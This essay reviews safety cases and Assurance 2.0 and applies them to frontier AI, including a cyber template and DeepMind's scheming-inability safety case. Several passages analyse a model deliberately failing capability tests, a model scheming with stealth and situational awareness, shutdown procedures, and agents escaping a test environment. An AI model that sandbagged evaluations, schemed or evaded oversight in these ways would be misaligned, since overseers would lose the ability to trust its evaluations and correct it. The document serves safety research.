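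He may well be right about the Nimrod, but supporters of safety cases can't explain away every failure like this, because then no failure could count against the method. Researchers who test a drug usually count the patients who forgot to take it, because doctors need to know what happens when they prescribe it to ordinary people. A regulator deciding whether to require safety cases likewise needs to know what companies, including those in a hurry, will actually write.

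### Does arguing for safety bias the author?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, thinks the task of arguing that a system is safe is partly to blame. In her best-known criticism, *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that safety cases invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her objections echo the problems Haddon-Cave found. An engineer whose job is to show that the Nimrod is safe will naturally see its 30 years of flying as support, and may never ask what would happen if fuel leaked near the hot pipe.

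The bias may also spread to regulators. On the System Safety mailing list in 2014, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson's view that regulators who read the argument adopt its authors' way of thinking, when they should act as opponents. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why the engineers who check airliner designs on behalf of the FAA don't "suffer from it in spades".

Hobbs (2015) says in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a safety case. But an engineer who fills in a checklist also wants the system to pass, and so may be biased too. Leveson's objection counts against safety cases in particular only if they make the bias worse than other methods do, and nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

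Other engineers accept only part of her criticism. Wilkinson, in a review of her paper on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, complained that she gave too much space to the Nimrod and that published North Sea data didn't support one of her statements. He added that the paper doesn't show that safety cases fail, and that she doesn't seem to have been trying to show this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. One proposed remedy is to publish a counter-case alongside the safety case.

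### What researchers have measured

Showing that an industry is safe is much easier than showing why. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, say that software in industries such as aviation has an excellent safety record, but they call the argument that this record justifies the industries' standards "unconvincing". Developers might follow a standard and build safe software because they are careful, even if the standard itself makes no difference. Some participants at a workshop Graydon and Holloway organised thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without the standards.

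It is also hard to tell whether safety cases reduced accidents in the North Sea oil industry. After the Piper Alpha explosion, the British government introduced safety cases offshore and moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator. Any fall in accidents afterwards could be due to either change, or to companies' fear of another explosion.

Researchers working for NASA have made the most sustained attempts to find out whether safety cases help. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2015) describes twelve examples of assurance cases in use and reviews the methods for evaluating such cases. In a 2017 follow-up, the same researchers identified seven claimed benefits, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better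 and make certification more efficient.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call this a valuable step but point out that the results come entirely from published literature, little of it systematic, and interviews in which practitioners reported on their own work. Practitioners are not the best judges of whether their own safety cases were worth the money, because they have put so much work into them.

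Graydon's *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases* (2020) turned the claims into testable hypotheses. In each, one form of argument gives a particular person more of some benefit than an alternative does. For example, a GSN diagram might help a regulator find more mistakes than a written report would. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that the benefit will also depend on the kind of system and the organisation building it, which the hypotheses leave out.

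The evidence on related topics is no better. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* examined methods for calculating how confident a reader should be in an argument's conclusion, and reports little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. The methods' inventors usually offered one worked example with a plausible answer rather than an experiment. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed engineers about the methods they use and what stops them from using others. Such interviews can show what engineers do, but not whether it prevents accidents.

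Habli, Alexander and Hawkins sketch a study that would come closer. It compares three ways of justifying aircraft software:

- a safety case in GSN
- a detailed hazard log
- the documents that DO-178C, the aviation software standard, already requires

Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether each method helped engineers understand how software failures contribute to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation.

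Even five years may be too short. Suppose software causes one serious incident in every ten million flight hours, and a fleet flies three million hours a year. The expected number of incidents over five years is 1.5, or 0.75 if safety cases halve the rate. The chance of no incidents is about 22% without safety cases and 47% with them, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that safety cases had worked. The study would also be expensive, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins doubt that industry would pay for it.

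### Aviation and the 737 MAX

The most favourable evidence for established practice is Bloomfield and Rushby's claim that failures of modern aircraft have come from flaws in requirements validation, never in verification. Graydon and Holloway cite some independent evidence that mistakes in requirements are a bigger problem than mistakes in implementing them.

The claim is impressive, but it depends on how investigators classify accidents. If software does something dangerous that no requirement forbade, the fault lies in the requirements by definition, even if better testing would have revealed the danger. Aviation's success with software also supports careful engineering in general, and perhaps detailed standards, more than it supports the structured arguments of safety cases. DO-178C lets developers summarise their compliance in a Software Accomplishment Summary, which Habli, Alexander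 and Hawkins treat as a rival to the safety case.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The crashes fit Bloomfield and Rushby's claim about where failures occur, because the engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor, which gave the MCAS software false readings.

But the crashes also count against the process that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, which by their own summary includes the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe in a civil aircraft. The manufacturer had decades of experience, the rule was well known, and the FAA still certified the aircraft. The rule protects passengers only if engineers recognise which faults could be catastrophic, and they have no test for overlooked or underestimated hazards comparable to testing software against a written requirement.

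The two 737 MAX crashes don't outweigh aviation's safety record, and Bloomfield and Rushby also blame wider organisational failures. But if the safety process gets credit for safe flights, it should also take some of the blame for crashes. Regulators grounded the aircraft afterwards, and Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors. Aviation is safe partly because it has learned from accidents like these, which doesn't much help an AI developer trying to prevent a first catastrophe.

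### Would the benefits carry over to AI?

Graydon and Holloway warn that a standard may work better for older systems than for newer ones that are more complex or autonomous. Rules based on past mistakes can go out of date. For instance, a rule against most jumps back to an earlier instruction might have prevented errors in assembly language, but it can't be applied to most modern programming languages.

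Frontier AI has little accident history from which to derive such rules, and its designs change within months. A developer would probably withdraw a model before a five-year study of it was finished. Verification has the best record of any part of aviation's process, but it is also one of the hardest parts to apply to a neural network.

York's engineers have one reason to think that safety cases might help more with AI than with aircraft. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest that a more rigorous argument would make very little difference to an ordinary airliner's wheel-braking software, because existing practice already handles it well, but would reduce incidents with a system that taxis an uncrewed aircraft by itself. They offer this only as a plausible hypothesis, and add that too much rigour could backfire if mathematical notation made the argument hard to discuss or hid uncertainties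 that are difficult to formalise.

Some experiments would be cheaper with AI. Managers are unlikely to pay for the same aircraft assurance work twice, but an AI company could give several teams copies of one model with a planted flaw. Half the teams would write a safety case and half would look for reasons not to release the model. If the teams writing safety cases missed the flaw more often, that would support Leveson's objection. The result would apply only to flaws like the planted one, and it wouldn't show how the company would behave when a release was at stake.

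### Should safety cases be a priority for AI researchers?

Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for frontier AI but acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. They add that such evidence is hard to produce and that practitioners mostly consider the method effective. AI safety researchers disagree about how much effort to put into safety cases while this evidence is lacking.

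Joshua Clymer, the lead author of the 2024 framework for AI safety cases, expects most of the value of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Working on them made him notice that a model might have a fault too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. If that fault could spread from one copy of the model to others, a company might need several different models that were unlikely to share it. Yet he thinks that publishing a comprehensive safety case takes more work than it is worth, and that ordinary alignment or control research at an AI company would be more useful. For near-term policy, he prefers that companies publish reports disclosing the risks they have observed.

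Ryan Greenblatt's complaint that safety cases harm researchers' judgment is close to Leveson's objection. He also worries about tests designed for use in a safety case, because a company would include a result showing that the model was safe but might carry on anyway if the result showed danger. He would prefer work that could produce convincing evidence of danger. His colleague Buck Shlegeris complains more broadly that researchers spend too much time on scenarios in which there is enough political will for expensive precautions. Others still think safety cases should be a priority, because a company that wants to release a potentially unsafe system should have to explain why it is safe enough.

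Clymer and Greenblatt therefore agree on risk reports for now, although they disagree about how writing a safety case affects its author. Experiments could help to settle that disagreement, but not whether companies will stop when a safety case's argument fails, which depends more on law and competition.

If Clymer is right about the benefit, who writes the case also matters. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), Bloomfield distinguishes people who produce good cases because they struggle from those who do so despite struggling. AI tools could save the second group a lot of work, but might deprive the first of the understanding that made their cases good. Bloomfield also warned that such tools can displace people's own thinking. When he asked ChatGPT and Gemini to find defeaters for a real project, they found the general class of the defeater he considered most important,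 but not the defeater itself.

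## What does Assurance 2.0 demand of a safety argument?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, proposed a stricter kind of assurance case, partly to counter the confirmation bias that critics such as Leveson find in ordinary ones. They keep the claims, arguments and evidence of CAE, but limit how an author may connect them and expect the author to look for reasons the case might be wrong.

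The goal of Assurance 2.0 is an "indefeasible" case, which means its authors have examined doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no credible new doubt would change the decision. Small doubts may remain if the authors know about them. Suppose a company wants to release a model because it could not complete the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities. If a reviewer finds a misspelled file name in the test report, the decision stands. If the reviewer finds that the testers forgot to give the model a web browser, the decision might change, so the case was not indefeasible.

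Assurance 2.0 is mainly for conventional systems, such as flight controls, which their developers understand almost completely. Developers of general-purpose models lack that understanding, so anyone who applies the method to such a model should expect larger doubts to remain.

### Steps that leave no gap

Under Assurance 2.0, a safety argument starts with a precise top claim. "The model is safe from misuse" is too vague. A better claim would be that, for a year after its public release, the model will not enable an untrained person to break into a hospital's network.

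Claims lower in the argument need the same care. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, an analyst argues that a system is reliable because it "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures don't count, so the analyst changes the claim to N successes in a row and no failures at any other time.

The author may use only five kinds of argument step, called building blocks. The hospital example is invented.

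| Block | What it does | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Safe from misuse" becomes the claim about untrained people and hospitals |
| Decomposition | Divides a claim into parts | One claim covers software flaws and another covers stolen passwords |
| Substitution | Supports a claim about one thing with a claim about another | The model can't exploit flaws in a hospital's software because it can't exploit those in a set of exercises |
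| Calculation | Works out a value from other values | The number of successful attacks follows from the number of attempts and how often the filters fail |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to an observation | The test report shows that the model failed the exercises |

Each step should be deductive, which means that if the supporting claims are true, the claim above them must be true as well. In an inductive step, the supporting claims only make it more likely. A side-claim states what else has to be true for the step to work:

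(side-claim and all the subclaims) → parent claim

Dividing break-ins into software flaws and stolen passwords doesn't make the argument deductive by itself, because an attacker might instead persuade a receptionist to open an infected attachment. The side-claim would be that there are no other routes and that the argument also covers combinations of the two. The author has to support this with evidence or label it as an assumption. A reviewer who sees the side-claim is more likely to notice a missing route, such as the receptionist.

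Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to rely on "theories", reusable explanations of why a method works, which specialists write and review separately. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the idea with an example from Holloway, in which a teenager called Jon asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. Holloway argues that Tim is a safe driver because he has met the legal requirements, has had no accidents, is known for driving safely and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual.

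These points seem reasonable, but Jon's father can't tell whether they are the most important ones or whether they are enough. Specialists could answer both questions in a theory of young men's driving, based on accident statistics. The father would then only have to check that the theory was credible and applied to Tim.

The developer in the hospital example needs a theory of when a model's failure on a set of exercises shows that it couldn't attack a real network. If researchers agreed on one, many developers could use it. Until then, each developer has to defend the substitution step from scratch, and most of the argument depends on that step.

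### Weighing a failed test

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, separate claims about "something measured" from claims about "something useful". Their example is American aircraft in the Second World War. Aircraft that returned from combat had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Using these figures to justify more armour on the fuselage would have been a mistake, because they covered only aircraft that had survived. Those with heavy engine damage had not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting armour where there were no holes. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it judged its filters only by the attacks they had caught.

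To decide how well a measurement supports a useful claim, the author can use a confirmation measure. One comes from the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

weight of evidence = log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

C is the claim and E is the evidence. The top of the fraction is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the bottom is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the two are equal, the logarithm is zero and the evidence neither supports nor undermines the claim.

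Suppose the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and the evidence is that it failed a test. A model without the capability fails with probability 0.9, because it occasionally passes by luck. On a poor test, a model with the capability fails with probability 0.6, perhaps because the testers gave it bad tools. The ratio of these probabilities is only 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. On a better test, a model with the capability fails with probability 0.05, and the ratio is 0.9 / 0.05 = 18.

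Deliberate underperformance raises the second probability because it gives a capable model another way to fail. Suppose a capable model has a 30% chance of failing the better test on purpose, and a 5% chance of failing when it tries to pass. Its total probability of failing is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.335, and the ratio falls from 18 to 2.7.

| | Poor test | Better test | Better test, with possible deliberate failure |
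|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failing without the capability | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of failing with the capability | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.335 |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 18 | 2.7 |
| Weight of evidence (logarithm to base 10) | 0.18 | 1.26 | 0.43 |
| Confidence after the test, starting from 50% | 60% | 95% | 73% |

Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem, because a model that fails on purpose can do so every time. With a 30% chance of deliberate failure, failing the better test twice leaves the ratio at about 2.7. It would be 324 if the model always tried its best and the results were independent. The same 30% chance keeps the ratio below 3.4 however many tests of this kind the model fails.

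Bloomfield and Rushby recommend diverse evidence, meaning a second result that would be surprising, even after the first, if the claim were false. For example, the developer could train the model further on the exercises and test it again. Suppose that after this training, a model trying to fail would have only a 10% chance of still hiding its ability, and the other probabilities stay the same. A second failure would then raise the ratio to about 18.

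The measure also shows when confidence comes from something other than the evidence. Someone already 95% sure that a small model lacked the capability would be about 97% sure after the poor test, but very little of that confidence would come from the test.

The 30% and 10% are invented, and a developer would struggle to justify any figures. Bloomfield and Rushby don't want a numerical threshold treated as a rigid rule. They suggest trying different numbers to see which assumptions matter, and otherwise judging qualitatively whether the evidence would be surprising if the claim were false. This example shows that a developer should investigate deliberate failure before writing more exercises of the same kind.

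### Three places to attack an argument

The author also has to search for defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types by what they attack:

- A **rebutting** defeater gives a reason to think that a claim is false. The developer claims that the model can't break into a hospital's network, but an outside team has used it to do so in an authorised trial.
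- An **undercutting** defeater attacks an inference. The model did fail the exercises, but hospitals may run older software that is easier to attack.
- An **undermining** defeater attacks the evidence. The program that marked the exercises counted some successful attacks as failures.

Other authors use fewer types of defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) has only two, rebutting and undercutting, and Bloomfield and Rushby count inadequate evidence as an undercutting defeater.

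A defeater often starts as a vague doubt, such as "something is wrong with these test results". The author investigates and either dismisses the doubt or turns it into a specific claim, for example that the marking program missed successful attacks. Until someone settles the matter, the claim that the model failed at the attacks counts as unsupported rather than false, because a faulty marking program doesn't show that the model succeeded.

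If the defeater is right, it is "sustained", and the developer has to correct the marks or repeat the test. If it is wrong, the author can refute it with a second defeater, such as a manual check that found no missed attacks. The author can keep the exchange in the case so later reviewers with the same doubt can see the answer.

An author can also build the main argument out of refutations, which is called eliminative argumentation. The author starts with "the system is unsafe" and tries to refute it. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein developed the method from Francis Bacon's suggestion in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. Engineers have used it on the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The method encourages people to think about failure, but the author still has to show that the list of reasons why the system might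 be unsafe is complete, because an author who refutes every known way to attack a hospital may still miss an unknown one.

Bloomfield and Rushby let authors accept some sustained defeaters as residual doubts if the risk is low enough. They sort these risks into four levels:

- **Significant**: one doubt alone exceeds the threshold for concern, so the author must eliminate or reduce it.
- **Minor**: one doubt is acceptable, but many could add up. When people have to settle questions that a code-checking program couldn't, "10 might be OK, but not 100".
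- **Manageable**: a group of minor doubts is small enough, in number and total severity, to stay below the threshold.
- **Negligible**: the doubts are trivial even together, like a program's complaints about coding style.

Assurance 2.0 allows a finished case to contain only negligible doubts and minor ones that are manageable as a group. So the developer in the hospital example couldn't just list "the model may have failed on purpose" as a residual doubt, because that possibility removes most of the test's value in the calculation.

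An author is supposed to stop searching for defeaters once the argument is indefeasible, but this rule is hard to apply because an author who can't think of another defeater may have found them all or may have run out of ideas. Diemert and colleagues found that uncertainty about when to stop looking for defeaters was among the barriers to assessing confidence.

### Does deduction remove doubt or move it?

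An author can make even a bad argument deductive by adding a side-claim. For example, the step from "the model failed 50 exercises" to "it probably can't attack a hospital" is inductive. If the author adds "a model that fails these exercises can't attack a hospital", the conclusion follows deductively. But the argument is no more convincing than before, because the side-claim is as doubtful as the inductive step it replaced.

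Bloomfield and Rushby reply that "every inductive step harbors an anonymous doubt", and that authors should remove the doubt or at least identify it so that others can examine it. They don't claim that deduction makes the conclusion certain, because the premises are only "reasonable or plausible". They allow inductive steps where strictly necessary, if the author justifies the gap as an assumption or records it as a residual risk.

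This is a good answer to the charge that the demand is empty, because a reviewer can ask for evidence that the exercises resemble a hospital's network, whereas a reviewer who reads only "probably" doesn't know what to ask for. But it doesn't explain how to settle whether the exercises do resemble the network. To support the claim that a list of hazards is complete, Bloomfield and Rushby would accept evidence that engineers diligently used a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. Such evidence makes it more likely that the list is complete but doesn't guarantee it, so the step from evidence to claim is still uncertain.

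Assurance 2.0 requires engineers to weigh the evidence for an argument's premises, because logic alone can't show that they are true. This works well when engineers know from long experience how far to trust a method. Hazard analysis for general-purpose models has no comparable record, so a deductive case for such a model may consist of valid steps that depend on a few very doubtful premises. Seeing those premises helps a decision-maker, provided nobody mistakes valid logic for strong evidence.

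Putting every doubt into a premise also affects attempts to calculate overall confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby originally multiplied together the confidence in each premise, so twenty premises held with 99% confidence give about 82% for the top claim. Deleting five of them raises the figure to 86%, although the case now contains less evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby noticed this problem and replied that removing a necessary premise breaks the deduction, so the author would have to repair the argument and judge its confidence again.

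In August 2025 they stopped recommending this calculation for general use. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a replacement that considers how the subclaims relate to one another, including how independent and diverse they are. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) instead lets people writing a safety argument express confidence in vague but familiar words, which it represents with fuzzy sets, where something can belong to a category to some degree. A reader can then inspect the rule that combines the judgments.

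Engineers have had little experience with Assurance 2.0. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named it as a way of gaining confidence. The paper still uses it for a cyber safety case for frontier AI because it was among the most developed methods.

### Can language models find the defeaters?

The restrictions on argument steps should make it easier to automate the search for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that, with only five kinds of step, researchers could list the typical defeaters of each kind and have software check for them. For every decomposition, for instance, the software could raise the possibility that a part is missing.

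*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) uses logic programming to analyse what claims mean. In related experiments, Bloomfield and Rushby had language models such as ChatGPT rewrite each claim as an object, a property and an environment. Software could then detect, for example, that one claim is about a model in a test laboratory and the claim above it is about the same model in a hospital.

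Other researchers ask a language model for defeaters directly. The GPT-4 Turbo study did this using the concepts of eliminative argumentation. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested how well language models could find defeaters in two case studies, which an earlier proposal had not done. Both studies are at least two years old, so they are weak evidence about current models. They also can't show that a search is complete, because an analyst can check the model's suggestions only against defeaters that are already known. Bloomfield's experience with ChatGPT and Gemini likewise suggests using such tools to start the search rather than to end it.

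Once people have found a defeater, they need to record it in a way that others can understand. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, June 2026) provides a template for this. The team reviewed 46 papers, and two team members independently coded the problems and good practices they found. From these the team drew up 16 criteria, such as recording who found the defeater, what would trigger a new assessment and which risks remain. The card groups the criteria under six questions. The middle column below summarises one of the team's cards, for a drone that flies beyond its pilot's sight, and the last column is an invented card for the AI example.

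| Question | Drone | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What? | When its sensors disagree, the drone switches between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it | The model may have failed the exercises on purpose |
| Why? | The argument treats several sensors as backups, but badly calibrated ones can reinforce each other's errors | The argument assumes that the model tried its best |
| Who? | Specialists in safety, machine perception and flight rules | The evaluators and an outside team |
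| When? | In glare or partial cloud; in 15% of 100 test missions | When the model recognises a test |
| Where? | The software that combines the sensors' data | Every test of dangerous capabilities |
| How? | Stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun | Train the model further on the exercises and test it again |

The format is useful because it puts causes and remedies on the same page, where a reader can spot a mismatch. The drone card lists both glare and radar clutter as causes, but its remedy, moving the camera, only helps with glare. The card marks the defeater as open and includes the risk that the drone could still miss another aircraft.

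The second case study concerns a DNA circuit meant to detect the order in which chemical inputs arrive. Writing the card revealed that the safety argument relied on reaction speeds from idealised conditions. Gohar and colleagues also published 12 more cards from seven systems. They found that some defeaters in the literature amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", and that the card's questions prompted authors to explain how the failure would happen.

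These results show that the team can apply its own template to very different systems, but not that other engineers would find more defeaters with it or that reviewers would make better decisions. Gohar and colleagues leave user studies for later. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which an author fills in cards for trivial problems and leaves out serious ones to make the case look robust. They suggest formal tests of completeness, automated searches of failure records and assessment by outsiders as partial remedies.

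## What did Assurance 2.0 find when applied to frontier safety cases?

Stephen Barrett has led two attempts to apply Assurance 2.0 to frontier safety cases, both through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce. In 2025 his team extended the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues and tried to calculate how much confidence it deserved. In 2026 another team reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Bloomfield commented on the first paper and co-wrote the second, so neither is an independent test of his and Rushby's method.

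### Filling a gap in the cyber template

As York's engineers complained, the cyber template has no argument linking its claim about novel attacks to monitoring after release. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett's team wrote one, with invented figures. In outline:

- **Claim**: the model poses no risk of harm from novel cyberattacks.
  - **Claim**: the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline.
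    - **Claim**: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
    - **Claim**: the developer revises the safety case within five days of detection.
    - **Claim**: the developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety claim becoming false.
    - **Side-claim**: these activities follow one another without delay.
  - **Claim**: a novel attack that uses AI will not cause more than $1 billion of harm in seven days.
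    - **Support**: no novel attack in the past caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection.

A reviewer can now ask, for example, what happens if the revision is ready on a Friday evening and nobody with the authority to shut down the model is at work until Monday. The outline also shows that the developer's seven days begin with the attack, while the historical losses are counted from its detection. An attack that did $2 billion of damage in its first few hours could therefore be consistent with the historical claim. The team does not present the argument as strong, and notes that it considers only financial harm.

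The team added two defeaters. The first is that some novel attacks stayed hidden for weeks even before attackers had AI to help them. The second is that executives under pressure to keep the model online may ignore the shutdown procedure. A successful drill shows that staff can shut the model down, but it doesn't test whether their managers would accept the lost revenue.

The team thought the first defeater was probably right, in which case the argument fails. To see what Assurance 2.0 would require next, they assumed that monitoring would eventually find every attack, though perhaps late. The developer would then have to assess the risk of late detection. But nobody can estimate the harm from a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, which is why the template relied on monitoring. The team suggested arguing instead that society could recover from an attack. For instance, a developer might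 try to show that hospitals can restore their systems regardless of how an attacker got in.

### Why a single number is hard to defend

Next, the team assigned an illustrative confidence to each part of the seven-day argument.

| Claim | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within a day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
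| The developer revises the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the model offline within a day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| There are no delays between these activities | – | 80% | 80% |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives an overall confidence of 17%, which is correct only if the seven judgments are independent. Assurance 2.0 also offers a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each judgment and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts add up to 150%, so the method guarantees no confidence.

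The judgments are unlikely to be independent, because the same staff and budget may support both monitoring and shutdown, so a company that does one well will probably do the other well too. If the doubts overlapped as much as possible, confidence in the seven-day claim would be 60%, the lowest of the seven figures. The judgments are therefore consistent with any confidence level from 0 to 60%.

The developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts to reach 95% by multiplication. The team doubted that anyone could justify such figures for forecasts about attackers and executives. A complete safety case would have many more parts, and 95% may be too low for a severe danger. In Diemert and colleagues' interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 viewed numerical confidence methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

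The numbers are more useful for comparing doubts. Suppose that refuting the first defeater would raise confidence in the monitoring evidence from 60% to 85%, and refuting the second would raise confidence in the shutdown evidence from 80% to 90%. The total, found by multiplication, would rise to 25% in the first case and 20% in the second, so investigating the first defeater looks more worthwhile. This ranking holds whatever the other five numbers are, because they scale both totals equally, but it depends on guesses about how much each investigation would help.

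Another option is to put the probability inside the safety claim. The developer could claim that the chance of cyber misuse causing more than a stated amount of damage is at most a stated percentage. It would then have to support that percentage with evidence about its own model and safeguards, instead of calculating it with a general formula. The team left this for future work. It recommended that executives deciding on a release see any confidence figure beside separate ratings of the evidence, the argument and the agreement among experts.

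### Fifty copies of one model as a panel of experts

The team also tried to obtain probabilities using the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. The team did not have time to recruit human experts, so it used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini instead.

1. The team set up 50 copies of the model and gave each a role, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst, from a list of 40.
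2. Each copy estimated the probability of an event.
3. If the standard deviation of the estimates was 10 percentage points or more, the copies saw one another's answers and tried again, for up to five rounds.
4. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose estimates had changed least between rounds.

The team first tried this on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers became known after the model's training data ended. It reports that the panel was better calibrated on these questions than the site's human forecasters. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. But good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. If 40 of the 100 answers were "yes", someone who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help predict the answer to any particular question. The panel's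 estimates were less extreme than the site's, so its good calibration may partly reflect caution.

The panel then estimated the probability that each of the eight defeaters in the original cyber template was true. It gave a 71% probability that cyber risks would outpace monitoring, and 66% that evaluators under pressure would choose biased tasks. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The other was 19%, for the defeater that a model would scheme to resist fine-tuning.

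When the team repeated the procedure ten times, the estimates had standard deviations of only four to seven points. The procedure is therefore consistent, but its estimates could still be wrong. Fifty copies of one model have the same training and the same knowledge gaps, and calling one of them an economist doesn't give it any new data. The weighting also favours copies that keep their original estimates, whether or not they have a good reason. And a claim such as "aggregated scores miss real capabilities" has no date on which someone can check the answer, so success on Metaculus questions is weak evidence that the procedure can judge such claims.

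The team expects developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from language models. Its less ambitious proposals, a checklist of common errors and three rounds of criticism, are easier to defend. The checklist would prompt a developer to notice, for example, that it had chosen an unusually hard test and to replace it with an easier one, because failing a very hard test is poor evidence that a model is harmless. Criticism would come first from within the group writing the safety case, then from elsewhere in the company, and finally from outsiders. The team cites a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

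### DeepMind's argument about scheming

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025, which gave outsiders a real frontier argument to criticise. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers each examined it for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months in total.

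- **Claim**: the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned.
  - **Claim**: to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances).
    - **Support**: people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth; experts agree that it would also need situational awareness.
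  - **Claim**: the model lacks at least one of these abilities.
    - **Support**: its results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

If a model needs both abilities, the lack of either is enough to make it safe. The reviewers listed the use of "either" as a fault because CAE guidance discourages it. That objection seems weak. If DeepMind were 80% sure that the model lacked stealth and, independently, 80% sure that it lacked situational awareness, it could be 96% sure that the model lacked at least one. The better objection is that the two findings may not be independent, since a model that deliberately underperformed could fail both sets of tests.

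The reviewers also found that DeepMind had left out much of what an engineer would need to judge the argument.

| Subject | What DeepMind provided | What the reviewers wanted to know |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | No definition in the paper; another DeepMind paper left the threshold to society | How many deaths or how much damage the claim covers |
| The system | A description of the tested models | Whether the claim also covers the tools, memory and filters around a model |
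| Place of use | "Internal deployment" | Whether this means DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees |
| Oversight | A comparison with the oversight of human staff | Who checks the model's work, how quickly, and who can stop it |
| Hazard analysis | Three informal threat models, about sabotage of code, research and decisions | A list of hazards with causes and severity, and a reason to think it is complete |
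| Remaining doubts | A frank list of defeaters | How much risk each one leaves and why that is acceptable |

The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They also had to draw up their own model of the system, with eleven components including memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model. This matters for situational awareness because the instructions or stored notes of a model in use may describe its circumstances, even if the model could not work them out during a test.

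The reviewers identified routes to severe harm that require neither ability. An employee might mistakenly give the model far too much access, or engineers might rely on it so heavily that they no longer understand their own safety systems. One of the mistakes the reviewers listed was failing to isolate a test environment properly. Three months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

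### How strong was the evidence?

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether DeepMind's evidence would be more surprising if the claim were false. They reported their judgments on a five-point verbal scale, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They didn't publish numbers because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Ability | Claim | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
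| Stealth | The tests reflect the stealth that real scheming would require | Moderate |
| Stealth | The model does worse on the tests than humans | Moderate |
| Stealth | The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| Situational awareness | The model fails the tests | Moderate |
| Situational awareness | A model that fails the tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Situational awareness | The model lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

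The evidence is better for what the model did in the tests than for what it could do in real use. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't complete a task without changing a configuration file. The eleven failures therefore amount to about three separate pieces of evidence. A model that understands its situation well might also fail because it is bad at using tools. Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim much support.

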